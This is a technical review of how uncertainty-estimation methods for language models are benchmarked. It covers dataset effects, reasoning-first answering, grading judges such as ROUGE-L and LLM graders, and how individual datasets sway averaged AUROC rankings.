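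The beam-search estimate provably has a smaller expected squared error than random sampling whenever the candidates together hold more than 1 − 1/(2√*M*) of the probability, which is 84% for ten candidates. About 23% of the TriviaQA questions met that condition, as did 30–40% of those with very short answers. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and beam search improved results on average over six datasets. The new version changes both how the candidates are produced and how they are weighted, so the improvement can't be credited to either change alone. Still, it suggests that agreement-based methods do worse on short answers when they use a small random sample and count every answer equally. The new version needs token probabilities, so it can't be used with models that return only text.

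Freer phrasing causes a different problem. When asked who is visiting Jessica, a model might answer "Annie, Melanie and Josh" once and "her friends Annie, Melanie and Josh" the next time. The second answer implies the first, but the first doesn't imply that they are her friends. Semantic entropy requires implication in both directions, so it may count two meanings even though the model is sure who is coming. Methods that use degrees of similarity should suffer less. Wang and Zhang's results are consistent with this, since KLE, which softens the clusters, beats semantic entropy by 2.9 points on CoQA but only 1.5 on TriviaQA. The results are only suggestive, because Wang and Zhang did not vary the phrasing while keeping the questions fixed.

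Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, chose four datasets with very different answers. BoolQ asks for yes or no, SQuAD 2.0 for a short span from a passage, TriviaQA for a name and GSM8K for the result of a school mathematics problem. They used one model, the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2, and usually 500 questions per dataset. For SQuAD they removed the unanswerable questions, which left 310 for most methods. CoCoA, one of the methods, multiplies an uncertainty computed from token probabilities by the answer's average dissimilarity to ten samples. These are the AUROC values:

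| Method | BoolQ | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one response | 0.646 | 0.573 | 0.700 | 0.548 |
| Stated confidence, five responses | 0.636 | 0.746 | 0.690 | 0.736 |
| Agreement among five samples | – | 0.758 | 0.793 | – |
| Probability of the answer | 0.673 | 0.836 | 0.841 | 0.838 |
| CoCoA | 0.687 | 0.844 | 0.841 | 0.786 |

On GSM8K, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but only 65% of its answers were right. Because the score hardly varies, it barely separates right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC is only 0.548. The five-response version divides the summed confidence of the responses that give the majority answer by the summed confidence of all five. If every response has a stated confidence of 99%, the result is simply the share of responses that give the majority answer, so most of the gain on GSM8K must come from agreement.

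The same procedure gains nothing on BoolQ, which may be partly because the questions have only two possible answers. A model that guesses at random between yes and no will give the same answer all five times in one case out of 16, and at least four times in three cases out of eight, so it can look confident when it doesn't know the answer. Independent wrong guesses rarely match when the answers are numbers or names. This can't be the whole explanation, because using five responses didn't help on TriviaQA either, although the single stated confidence was already more informative there than on the other datasets.

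Agreement among samples scores 0.05 lower than the probability of the answer on TriviaQA and 0.08 lower on SQuAD. The wider gap on SQuAD would be expected if answers from a passage vary more in wording, but the SQuAD scores depend on only 34 to 52 wrong answers. Hobelsberger and colleagues conclude that task structure strongly affects which method is most useful. In their results, the best-calibrated method also differs by dataset. It is stated confidence over several responses on BoolQ, agreement on TriviaQA, and CoCoA on the other two datasets.

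With lettered options, as in CommonsenseQA, two samples that both choose "C" have the same meaning, so clustering by meaning adds nothing to matching the letters. Sampling letters also gives only a rough estimate of the probabilities the model already assigns to the options. Asking the model to weigh the options against one another can add new information. T3 and UF, the two best methods on TruthfulQA in Wang and Zhang's comparison, do something like this. Their lead is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it, because they also use more elaborate prompts than the methods they beat.

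### Passages and earlier turns

SPUQ and Inverse-Entropy, which reword the question, came first and second on TriviaQA but second-last and last on CoQA, probably because CoQA questions depend on earlier turns. A trivia question contains everything needed to rephrase it, but a CoQA question may be just "Who?", and a rewrite such as "Who organised it?" asks something else. The answers would then differ because the questions do, and SPUQ would report uncertainty even when the model can answer the original question correctly.

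A second possibility is that rewording changes too little. The passage makes up most of the prompt and stays the same, so the model may misread the same sentence each time. In that case, wrong answers should get uncertainty scores that are too low, whereas if the rewrites change the meaning, correct answers should get scores that are too high.

Both are hypotheses. One could test the first by making each CoQA question self-contained, such as "Who is visiting Jessica?", before rewording it. If SPUQ then regained its ranking, the missing context would be the cause of its drop.

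Comparing short answers by their embeddings is unlikely, by itself, to explain SPUQ's low score on CoQA. In Wang and Zhang's table, SEU and SINdex also compare embeddings, and they score about three points higher. Inverse-Entropy also comes last on HotpotQA, whose questions make sense on their own, so missing context can't fully explain its low scores.

### Missing knowledge, several answers and unclear questions

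*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) separates reasons for uncertainty that ordinary datasets mix together. The researchers took questions with several correct answers and used GPT-5 to write three versions of each. The first has a single correct answer, so the model can be unsure only because it lacks knowledge. The second accepts any one of several answers, such as either of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third omits a detail needed to answer it, so a question about the first club to win three named European football trophies becomes one about the first to win "all three of those tournaments". Human annotators checked every question and rewrote many of the ambiguous ones, and 539 complete triplets remained. The subject of the question and the length of the model's answers stay roughly the same across versions, unlike in comparisons between TriviaQA and CoQA.

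The researchers ran 16 methods on five models. They scored the ambiguous questions together with the single-answer ones, and counted any answer to an ambiguous question as wrong unless the model asked for clarification. It almost never did: the highest rate for any model was 3.5%. This table gives the average PRR over the five models for six of the methods:

| Method | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One valid answer, plus ambiguous questions | All three types |
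|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Sequence entropy | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Deg | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |

(Semantic density measures how much of the sampled probability lies close in meaning to the answer. Sequence entropy averages the negative log-probability of the samples.)

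All 16 methods do best, on average, when missing knowledge is the only problem. The ranking also changes when several answers are valid. Semantic density drops from first place to eleventh, stated confidence drops from second to last, and semantic entropy rises from sixth to first.

The effect of several valid answers follows from the formulas. If *N* answers are equally good and the model divides its probability evenly among them, each gets 1/*N*, and the negative log-probability of whichever one it gives is

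$$U = -\log \frac{1}{N} = \log N$$

If a model assigns a probability of 0.1 to each of ten desert animals, each gets an uncertainty score of 2.3. A wrong answer to a single-answer question, given with probability 0.5, scores only 0.69, so the correct animal looks more doubtful than the wrong answer. Sampling has the same weakness, because five samples may contain five different animals, all of them correct. The researchers confirmed this effect by looking separately at correct answers, which got higher uncertainty scores when the question had several valid answers.

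Ambiguous questions have the opposite effect. The model consistently answers under one interpretation, so its answers are probable and agree with one another. These answers had lower uncertainty scores than ordinary wrong answers. Part of the fall in PRR may instead come from a higher share of wrong answers, which can itself change PRR. Adding the ambiguous questions raises GPT-4.1's share from about 5% to more than half. When the probability of the answer is used as the score, GPT-4.1's PRR falls from 0.495 to 0.424, but its AUROC rises slightly, from 0.722 to 0.729. Both metrics fall for the other four models.

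The averages also hide large differences between models. These are the PRR values for semantic entropy (SE) and stated confidence (SC):

| Model | SE, one answer | SE, several | SE, with ambiguous | SC, one answer | SC, several | SC, with ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.611 | 0.640 | 0.530 | 0.427 | 0.201 | 0.333 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.605 | 0.484 | 0.434 | 0.437 | 0.338 | 0.415 |
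| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.392 | 0.572 | 0.400 | 0.528 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.743 | 0.237 | 0.478 | 0.764 | 0.076 | 0.530 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.454 | 0.252 | 0.389 | 0.855 | 0.295 | 0.305 |

When questions have several valid answers, semantic entropy works almost as well as usual for the 8B Llama model and Qwen, but its performance degrades severely for the 70B Llama model. The researchers suggest as a possible explanation that a small model may have learned only one of the valid answers and keep repeating it, whereas a large model has learned several and alternates between them. This would be easy to check by counting how many of the valid answers each model can list.

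GPT-4.1's stated confidence has the highest PRR in the study, at 0.855, but this estimate is uncertain because the model got only 28 of the 539 single-answer questions wrong.

In a smaller experiment with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, adding ambiguous questions reversed the ranking of EigV and stated confidence. The experiment covered only five methods because these models do not provide token probabilities. For GPT-5.4, EigV led by 0.729 to 0.625 on single-answer questions, but stated confidence led by 0.577 to 0.445 once ambiguous questions were added. For GPT-5.6, EigV led by 0.506 to 0.478 before the addition, and stated confidence led by 0.387 to 0.304 after it. A model that answers an unclear question the same way every time may still state, when asked, that it could be wrong.

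This is the best evidence that the reason a model is uncertain can by itself change how methods rank. Applying it to the familiar datasets takes some inference. TriviaQA's questions mostly have one correct answer, so uncertainty there probably comes mostly from missing knowledge. A dataset with many "name one" questions, which have several correct answers, would put sampling-based methods at a disadvantage, even if its answers were as short as TriviaQA's.

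### Reasoning steps and code

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 21 methods on three kinds of task, using TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval. HumanEval is a set of 164 Python programming problems, graded by running tests on the code. They used two small Qwen3 models, two small Llama 3.2 models and DeepSeek-V3, and evaluated the methods with seven metrics, including AUROC, ECE and the Brier score. The models answered directly in one setting and wrote out their reasoning first in the other.

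For direct answers, the sampling-based methods Deg and EigV had the best average rank across the metrics and the four small models. Ou and colleagues report this as their overall result, but they also find that performance depends on the task and on how the model generates its answer. The two methods' AUROC ranking comes largely from the Llama models. On TriviaQA, Deg scores 83.6 for the 3B Llama model, while the probability of the answer scores 59.7. For Qwen3-4B the order reverses, with Deg at 75.7 and the probability at 84.7.

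The Llama result also conflicts with that of Hobelsberger and colleagues, who found that the probability of the answer outperformed agreement among samples on TriviaQA with a Llama 3.2 model of the same size. Their AUROC for the probability was 84.1, more than 24 points higher. Differences in the prompt, answer length and grading could all contribute, but we can't tell which from the published scores. "Trivia favours sampling" is therefore too simple an explanation even for a single dataset and model size.

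Reasoning first can change the ranking as much as moving to another dataset. These are AUROC values for five methods on Qwen3-1.7B:

| Method | TriviaQA, direct | TriviaQA, reasoning | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, reasoning | HumanEval, direct | HumanEval, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deg | 69.9 | 84.4 | 45.7 | 88.4 | 54.6 | 60.3 |
| BSDetector | 72.3 | 65.5 | 34.7 | 92.7 | 62.7 | 58.2 |
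| Semantic entropy | 69.9 | 80.6 | 45.9 | 74.2 | 53.1 | 50.1 |
| Probability of the answer | 67.6 | 69.2 | 47.3 | 70.8 | 56.1 | 57.2 |
| P(True) | 65.0 | 63.5 | 37.5 | 69.1 | 70.3 | 58.5 |

On GSM8K, all five methods are worse than chance when the model answers directly but useful when it reasons first, and BSDetector moves from last to first. Ou and colleagues report that, across models and methods, reasoning improved the ranking metrics by 33% on GSM8K and 4.5% on TriviaQA but worsened them by 2.1% on HumanEval. Sampling-based methods gained 16% on average, compared with 9.5% for methods that need only one response.

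Those percentages overstate the improvement in uncertainty estimation, because two of the three ranking metrics rise when the model gets more answers right. On GSM8K, Deg's area under the accuracy-rejection curve rises from 2 to 91 for this model, mainly because it could solve hardly any of the problems without working them out. Deg's AUROC also rises, from 45.7 to 88.4, but this does reflect a real gain in ranking.

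Ou and colleagues conjecture that written reasoning gives sampling-based methods more to compare, such as whether the intermediate steps are stable. Alternatively, correct calculations may all end in the same number while faulty ones end in different numbers. Comparing only the final numbers would help to distinguish these explanations.

Programs are harder to compare because two correct functions can share almost no text, and a single wrong character can make one of two nearly identical functions fail. In either case, the text gives little useful information to a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. This may be why Deg scores only 41.5 for DeepSeek-V3 on HumanEval, worse than chance, compared with 68.5 on GSM8K. Six of the seven methods that Ou and colleagues ran on that model scored below 50 on HumanEval. The benchmark has so few problems that the reported margins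 are four to five points either way, so small differences there mean little. Running the sampled programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs would show whether the text comparison is causing the low scores.

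## How the grading of answers changes the scores

AUROC compares uncertainty scores with the judge's marks, so a wrong mark can raise or lower it even if the uncertainty method stays the same. The number and kind of mistakes judges make vary between datasets. An average over datasets therefore reflects the quality of both the grading and the methods.

### Different judges, different marks

Many researchers grade an answer by the words it shares with the reference answer. A popular measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. If that sequence has *l* words, the answer *n* words and the reference *m* words, the usual version of the score is

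$$F_1 = \frac{2l}{n+m}$$

Suppose a model answers the dry-ice question with "Solid CO2 is commonly called dry ice". The answer has seven words and contains both words of the reference, so it scores 4/9, or 0.44. "Dry frost" is wrong but scores 0.50. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) counts an answer as correct if it scores at least 0.5, which would fail the correct sentence and pass the wrong phrase. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) sets the cut-off at 0.3, which would pass both answers. If the correct sentence grew to twelve words, its score would fall to 0.29 and miss both cut-offs.

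A language-model judge, such as the GPT-5.1 that Wang and Zhang use, takes the question, the reference and the answer, and labels the answer correct or incorrect.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, compared several judges with people. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer 150 questions from each of three datasets, using one short sentence per answer, and four people marked every answer. The table shows Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Each range covers the four people.

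| Judge | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, cut-off 0.1 | 0.41–0.47 | 0.48–0.55 | 0.10–0.13 |
| ROUGE-L, cut-off 0.3 | 0.07–0.09 | 0.26–0.29 | 0.38–0.48 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.50–0.61 | 0.67–0.77 | 0.65–0.79 |
| AlignScore | 0.71–0.79 | 0.77–0.88 | 0.59–0.90 |
| Language model (Qwen2.5-72B) | 0.68–0.84 | 0.75–0.80 | 0.70–1.00 |
| People with one another | 0.75–0.84 | 0.80–0.85 | 0.60–0.85 |

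(ROUGE-L recall here requires every word of the reference to appear in the answer, in order, and ignores any extra words. AlignScore is a small model trained to check whether two texts agree.)

The ROUGE-L cut-off that works better for TriviaQA is nearly useless for SimpleQA, and vice versa. A researcher who uses one cut-off for a whole table therefore grades some columns much less accurately than others. At a cut-off of 0.5, agreement with human graders was at most 0.03 on any of the three datasets, presumably because hardly any full-sentence answer scores that high. The language-model judge agreed with human graders about as well as they agreed with one another.

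### Random errors

Suppose first that the judge makes mistakes at random, flipping each mark with probability *p* regardless of the answer's uncertainty score. Ielanskyi and colleagues derive the effect on AUROC for a dataset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Take a pair of answers, one marked right and one marked wrong. There are three possibilities:

- Both marks are correct, with probability (1 − *p*)². The method puts the pair in the right order with probability equal to its true AUROC, *A*.
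- Both marks are false, with probability *p*². The method now gets credit for the wrong order, which has probability 1 − *A*.
- Exactly one mark is false, with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The two answers are really both right or both wrong, so either order is equally likely.

Adding these up gives

$$A_{\text{observed}} = A(1-p)^2 + (1-A)\,p^2 + p(1-p) = A(1-2p) + p$$

A true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.77 at a grading error rate of 5% and 0.71 at 15%, while a method that guesses stays at 0.50. The same formula applies to every method, so random errors bring the scores closer together but don't change their order, apart from chance variation. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits Menon and colleagues (2015) with the related result that the scoring rule which maximises AUROC on randomly corrupted labels also maximises it on clean labels.

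Most cells are far from balanced, however. Santilli and colleagues give a more general formula, which simplifies to

$$A_{\text{observed}} = A(1-a-b) + \frac{a+b}{2}$$

Here *a* is the share of answers marked wrong that are really right, and *b* is the share of answers marked right that are really wrong. If wrong answers are rare, *a* can be large even with an accurate judge. GPT-5-mini got about 22 of 500 CoQA questions wrong in one of Wang and Zhang's runs. A judge with a random error rate of 5% would mark about 21 of those wrong, along with about 24 correct answers, so more than half of the answers marked wrong would be right. A true AUROC of 0.80 would then be measured as 0.64. On HotpotQA, where the weakest model got about 370 of 500 questions wrong, the same judge would lower 0.80 to 0.76.

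Differences between methods shrink by the same factors. A one-point gap becomes 0.46 points in the CoQA cell and 0.85 in the HotpotQA cell. Random errors can therefore reverse the order of two means even though they preserve the order within each dataset, as with these two invented methods:

| | CoQA, true | CoQA, observed | HotpotQA, true | HotpotQA, observed | True mean | Observed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
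| Method X | 80.0 | 63.9 | 76.0 | 72.1 | 78.0 | 68.0 |
| Method Y | 74.0 | 61.1 | 80.0 | 75.5 | 77.0 | 68.3 |

The 5% is an illustration, not a measurement of GPT-5.1. A judge that rarely marks a correct answer wrong would distort the CoQA scores much less.

### Errors tied to particular answers

Real judges don't make mistakes at random. They have trouble with long answers, unusual phrasings and poor reference answers, and some uncertainty methods react to the same features. The six answers from the first worked example show why this matters. Answers A, C and D are correct, and the AUROC is 0.72. Now let the judge make one mistake and fail a correct answer:

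| Correct answer marked wrong | Its semantic entropy | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The three results average 0.67, exactly as the formula for random errors predicts. But a judge that always marks answers like D wrong will inflate semantic entropy's score, and one that always marks answers like A wrong will make it look worse than guessing. The same mistake would have the opposite effect on a second method that is confident about D and unsure about A, so it could reverse the two methods' ranking.

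Santilli and colleagues prove that, in general, a method's AUROC comes out too high if the judge tends to wrongly fail answers the method rates as uncertain and wrongly pass those it rates as certain. The opposite tendency makes the AUROC too low. Adding questions doesn't remove this error, because it is systematic.

### Answer length

Answer length is the best-documented feature that affects both the uncertainty score and the grade. Longer answers get lower probabilities and lower ROUGE-L scores. Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on four datasets with four models. The rank correlation with answer length was about 0.9 in magnitude for answer probability, between −0.5 and −0.7 for ROUGE-L, depending on the cut-off, and close to zero for the language-model judge.

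When ROUGE-L marks a long but correct answer wrong, a method based on the answer's probability has often assigned it high uncertainty too, and is wrongly credited with detecting an error. Answer length alone, used as an uncertainty score, was competitive with real methods when word-overlap metrics graded the answers but ranked last when language models graded them.

Trained methods can even learn the judge's bias. Santilli and colleagues trained two classifiers on the model's internal state, one with labels from ROUGE-L and one with labels from a language model. The first classifier's scores correlated with answer length at about 0.7 in absolute value, while the second's showed almost no correlation.

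*The Illusion of Progress* shows what a change of judge does to means over datasets. The study regraded the answers of a Llama and a Mistral model on NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA, replacing ROUGE-L with GPT-4o-mini. These are the mean AUROC values for four of the six methods:

| Method | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, GPT-4o-mini | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
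| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |

(Perplexity is a length-adjusted version of the answer's probability. Eigenscore and eRank measure how varied the model's internal representations are.)

Under ROUGE-L, eRank has the highest mean for Llama and Eigenscore for Mistral. Under GPT-4o-mini, semantic entropy leads for both. The effect also differs between datasets. Perplexity for Mistral loses 27 points on NQ-Open and 22 on TriviaQA but fewer than two on SQuAD, while for Llama it gains almost six on TriviaQA. No single correction could repair a published mean. (The study's headline figure, a drop of "45.9%", is the fall from 0.852 to 0.584 on NQ-Open as a share of the lower number. As a share of the original score, it is 31%.)

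The same study also gives some support for using length as an uncertainty score. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge and five solved examples in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers reached a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, second only to semantic entropy at 0.732. Santilli and colleagues had found length useless under such judges, but they asked for full sentences, whereas this prompt asked for concise answers. A model that writes a long answer despite this request may be less likely to know the answer. Sensitivity to length therefore doesn't prove that a method is flawed, since the problem comes from judges that penalise long answers whether or not they are correct.

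### Choosing a judge, or averaging over several

Ielanskyi and colleagues compared the method rankings that different judges produce on CoQA and SQuAD. Language-model judges gave similar rankings, and most word-overlap measures gave different ones. Two overlap measures, BLEU and ROUGE-2, gave rankings closer to those of the language models, but this is an artifact of how they score short texts. The standard code for ROUGE-2 returns zero if the answer or the reference has fewer than two words, and for BLEU the minimum is four. Most references in these datasets have only one or two words. A judge can therefore produce a plausible ranking while grading many answers incorrectly.

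This disagreement gives researchers room to choose a judge that suits their own method. To see how much, Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each of 14 methods finished in the top three across their question-answering tests. They did this first with an average over language-model judges, and then with whichever judge and settings most favoured the method. The table shows some of the results:

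| Method | Top three, average judge | Top three, most favourable judge |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Probability of the answer | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| TokenSAR | 6.2% | 6.2% |

Only TokenSAR, the part of SAR that weights tokens, gained nothing. A researcher can benefit without cheating, because each of these judges has appeared in published work or resembles one that has, and trying two or three before choosing one would look like ordinary care.

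Their remedy is to calculate the AUROC separately under several language-model judges, with different models and prompts, and average the results:

$$A_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k$$

With one judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC reached 0.04, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.08. Using four judges halved the standard deviation, and going beyond about ten helped little. All the judge calls for the study cost roughly $40, so expense is not a good reason to use only one judge.

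The halving follows from the sampling method. Ielanskyi and colleagues drew judges at random from a fixed pool of 14 runs, and the average of four such draws always has half the standard deviation of a single draw. The result shows how much the scores depend on the choice of judge, but not how close the average comes to human marks.

Averaging AUROC values across judges also does not remove the effect of random errors. If every judge has an error rate of 5%, a true AUROC of 0.80 on a balanced dataset is measured as 0.77 with each judge, so the average is also 0.77. Taking a majority vote on each answer before computing the AUROC would work better. With three judges whose errors are independent, the vote would reduce the error rate to 0.7% and bring the AUROC back to almost 0.80. Real judges often fail on the same answers, so the gain would be smaller.

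Neither approach can fix a bad reference answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most and found obvious labelling problems in most of them. One question asks what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are, and the reference is "(Wild) at", apparently a damaged "wild cat". Another asks who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year". Checking where judges disagree is an easy way to find such questions. But if all the judges follow a bad reference, they will agree and the error will go unnoticed.

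Some tasks avoid the problem because a simple rule can grade them exactly. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend adding tasks like programming, where tests can check the result. Multiple-choice questions can also be graded exactly, so Wang and Zhang's TruthfulQA scores are largely free of the judging errors that may affect the other three datasets.

### Checking judges against people

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveys 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation from the main archive of computational linguistics. Of these, 61 used automated judges, but only 14 of the 61 compared the judges' marks with human marks.

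Ilia and Aziz then measured how unchecked judges affect the rankings of uncertainty methods. They collected answers from four small Llama and Qwen models to 100 TriviaQA questions and 200 AmbigQA questions, half of them ambiguous. People marked the answers, and Ilia and Aziz used these marks to compute AUROC values for seven uncertainty methods, which they treated as the true ones. The automated judges ranged from exact matching to GPT-5.4-mini. Ilia and Aziz called a judge good if its F1 score against the human marks was above 0.7 and bad if it was below 0.3.

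Averaging their results over the twelve combinations of model and question set gives these changes in AUROC when an automated judge replaces people (no judge was medium for one of the twelve):

| Method's true rank | Good judges | Medium judges | Bad judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of seven | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| Fourth | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| Last | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.12 |

Poor judges hurt the best methods most and make the worst ones look better. In the true ranking for Qwen 7B on TriviaQA, the best method checks whether sampled answers contradict the main answer, and the worst measures the entropy of the sampled answers. The best method's average rank was 1.5 under good judges and 6.3 under bad ones, while the entropy method rose to an average rank of 1.3 under bad judges.

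Random grading errors can't explain all of this. They pull every AUROC towards 0.50, so they would also lower the best methods' scores most. But if a judge is right more often than not, its random errors can't move a score further above 0.50 or push it from above 0.50 to below. Under bad judges, the AUROC of that entropy measure rose from 0.67 to 0.96, and for Llama 8B on ambiguous questions the best method fell from 0.79 to 0.42, which is below chance.

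In four of the twelve combinations, however, the best method's AUROC rose under bad judges. These four include all three combinations in which the best method used the probability of the answer, which may mean that such methods share a bias with bad judges. Each combination had only 100 answers, so some methods may also have ranked first by chance, although Ilia and Aziz found similar patterns with repeated subsampling.

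A high F1 score doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking either. Judges with scores between 0.8 and 0.9 differed considerably in how well they reproduced the human ranking of methods. F1 reflects how many mistakes a judge makes, but not whether a method was confident about the misjudged answers, as with A in the earlier example, or unsure about them, as with D. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend marking a sample by hand, computing each method's AUROC from both sets of marks and comparing the rankings. In their tests, about 100 answers per combination were enough to tell good judges from bad ones.

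For grading the answers in Wang and Zhang's table, the evidence favours GPT-5.1 over any word-overlap measure. However, GPT-5.1 also grades the answers of GPT-5-mini, a related model that may share some of its factual errors. Giving the judge the reference answer should reduce this problem. But the same judge grades all twelve free-text cells, so its systematic errors don't cancel out in the mean, and some gaps between methods are tiny, such as SelfCheckGPT's 0.1-point lead over Deg. Wang and Zhang have released their data, so a second judge and a few hundred human marks could show whether the ranking holds.

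## How much each dataset influences an equally weighted mean

Even with equal weights, some datasets influence a ranking more than others, because only the differences between methods' scores affect the order. If every method gains ten points on one dataset, every mean rises by the same amount and the order stays the same.

*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) describes a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. Suppose the three are unrelated and publication scores have seven times the variance of each of the other two. Publications then account for 78% of the variation in the final scores, and teaching and administration for 11% each.

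### Influence shares

For a comparison of methods on *D* datasets, write *S*<sub>d</sub> for a method's score on dataset *d*, averaged over models, and *S̄* for its mean over the datasets. The influence share of dataset *d* is

$$I_d = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(S_d, \bar S)}{D\,\operatorname{Var}(\bar S)}$$

with the covariance and variance taken across methods. The shares always add up to one, because the datasets' scores divided by *D* add up to the mean:

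$$\sum_{d} I_d = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(\tfrac{1}{D}\sum_d S_d,\ \bar S\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(\bar S)} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\bar S)}{\operatorname{Var}(\bar S)} = 1$$

A dataset's share depends on its own variance plus its covariances with the other datasets. These are the figures for the AUROC of Wang and Zhang's eleven sampling-based methods:

| Dataset | Range of AUROC | Variance | Covariance with the other two | Sum | Influence share |
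|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 70.6–76.3 | 3.60 | 0.11 | 3.71 | 50% |
| HotpotQA | 76.2–80.3 | 1.64 | 1.65 | 3.29 | 45% |
| TriviaQA | 76.6–80.3 | 1.55 | −1.19 | 0.36 | 5% |

CoQA influences the mean most, mainly because the methods' scores differ most there. HotpotQA has more influence than TriviaQA, though their variances are almost equal, because its scores correlate with CoQA scores at 0.61. Methods that score well on HotpotQA tend to score well on CoQA too, so the two datasets move the mean in the same direction. TriviaQA scores correlate with CoQA scores at −0.58, so most of their effect on the mean cancels out.

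Exam researchers have used the same quantity since the 1960s and call it "effective weight". Paruolo and colleagues object that it can be negative, so it isn't literally a share of the variance. It can also exceed 100%. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy table of three systems and six tasks, where lower scores are better. Scores range from 10 to 15 on one task and stay between 0 and 5 on the others. The first task's influence share is 130%, and the system that is best on it has the best mean, although another system is best on three of the six tasks.

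Carlson (2014) shows in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish* that a component's unique contribution to the variance is unambiguously defined only if the components are uncorrelated. Paruolo and colleagues prefer a measure that, for a linear relationship, is the squared correlation between a component and the mean. This is 0.90 for HotpotQA, 0.52 for CoQA and 0.01 for TriviaQA. HotpotQA scores therefore predict the means best, although CoQA scores vary more. TriviaQA is far behind on both measures.

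Rescaling the scores doesn't make the shares equal either. Dividing each dataset's scores by their standard deviation gives all three the same spread, but the shares are then 52% for HotpotQA, 31% for CoQA and 16% for TriviaQA. HotpotQA gains because its scores correlate positively with those of both other datasets.

The shares also depend on which methods are in the comparison:

| Methods compared | CoQA | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
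|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven sampling-based methods | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Without Inverse-Entropy | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| Eleven plus eight versions of stated confidence | 39% | 29% | 32% |

Inverse-Entropy is well above average on TriviaQA and far below on CoQA, so it alone causes much of the cancellation between the two datasets. Without it, TriviaQA's share rises from 5% to 31%. A statement such as "CoQA decides half the ranking" therefore applies only to the methods being compared and may not hold for a different set.

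Some of the variation behind a dataset's share may also be noise. Brennan (2016), in *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory*, describes an exam with 100 multiple-choice questions and four free-response questions, which contribute 60% and 40% of the score range. The free-response part accounts for 42% of the variance in the candidates' underlying scores but 68% of the variance due to measurement error. CoQA could similarly account for more of the error variance than of the variance in underlying scores, because some of its AUROC values are based on few wrong answers.

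### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A more direct test is to remove a dataset and rank the methods again. This table shows the mean AUROC for six of the eleven methods, with ranks among all eleven in brackets:

| Method | All three datasets | Without CoQA | Without HotpotQA | Without TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 78.28 (1) | 79.27 (2) | 77.25 (3) | 78.31 (1) |
| Deg | 78.18 (2) | 79.15 (3) | 77.28 (1) | 78.11 (3) |
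| KLE | 78.08 (3) | 78.99 (4) | 77.26 (2) | 78.00 (4) |
| SNNE | 78.05 (4) | 78.98 (5) | 77.04 (4) | 78.13 (2) |
| SPUQ | 77.58 (6) | 79.95 (1) | 76.59 (6) | 76.19 (9) |
| Inverse-Entropy | 75.57 (11) | 78.06 (7) | 75.23 (10) | 73.42 (11) |

Without CoQA in the mean, SPUQ moves from sixth place to first and leads by 0.7 points. Without HotpotQA, Deg, KLE and SelfCheckGPT are effectively tied for first, with Deg 0.02 points ahead of KLE and 0.04 ahead of SelfCheckGPT. Without TriviaQA, SelfCheckGPT stays first.

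TriviaQA matters to the overall mean despite its 5% share. The methods' means without TriviaQA correlate with their full means at 0.90, compared with 0.97 without HotpotQA, which has a 45% share. HotpotQA's scores resemble the overall mean, so the other two datasets give much the same result without it. TriviaQA offsets CoQA, so removing it widens the gap between the best and worst means from 2.7 points to 4.9, and SPUQ drops to ninth.

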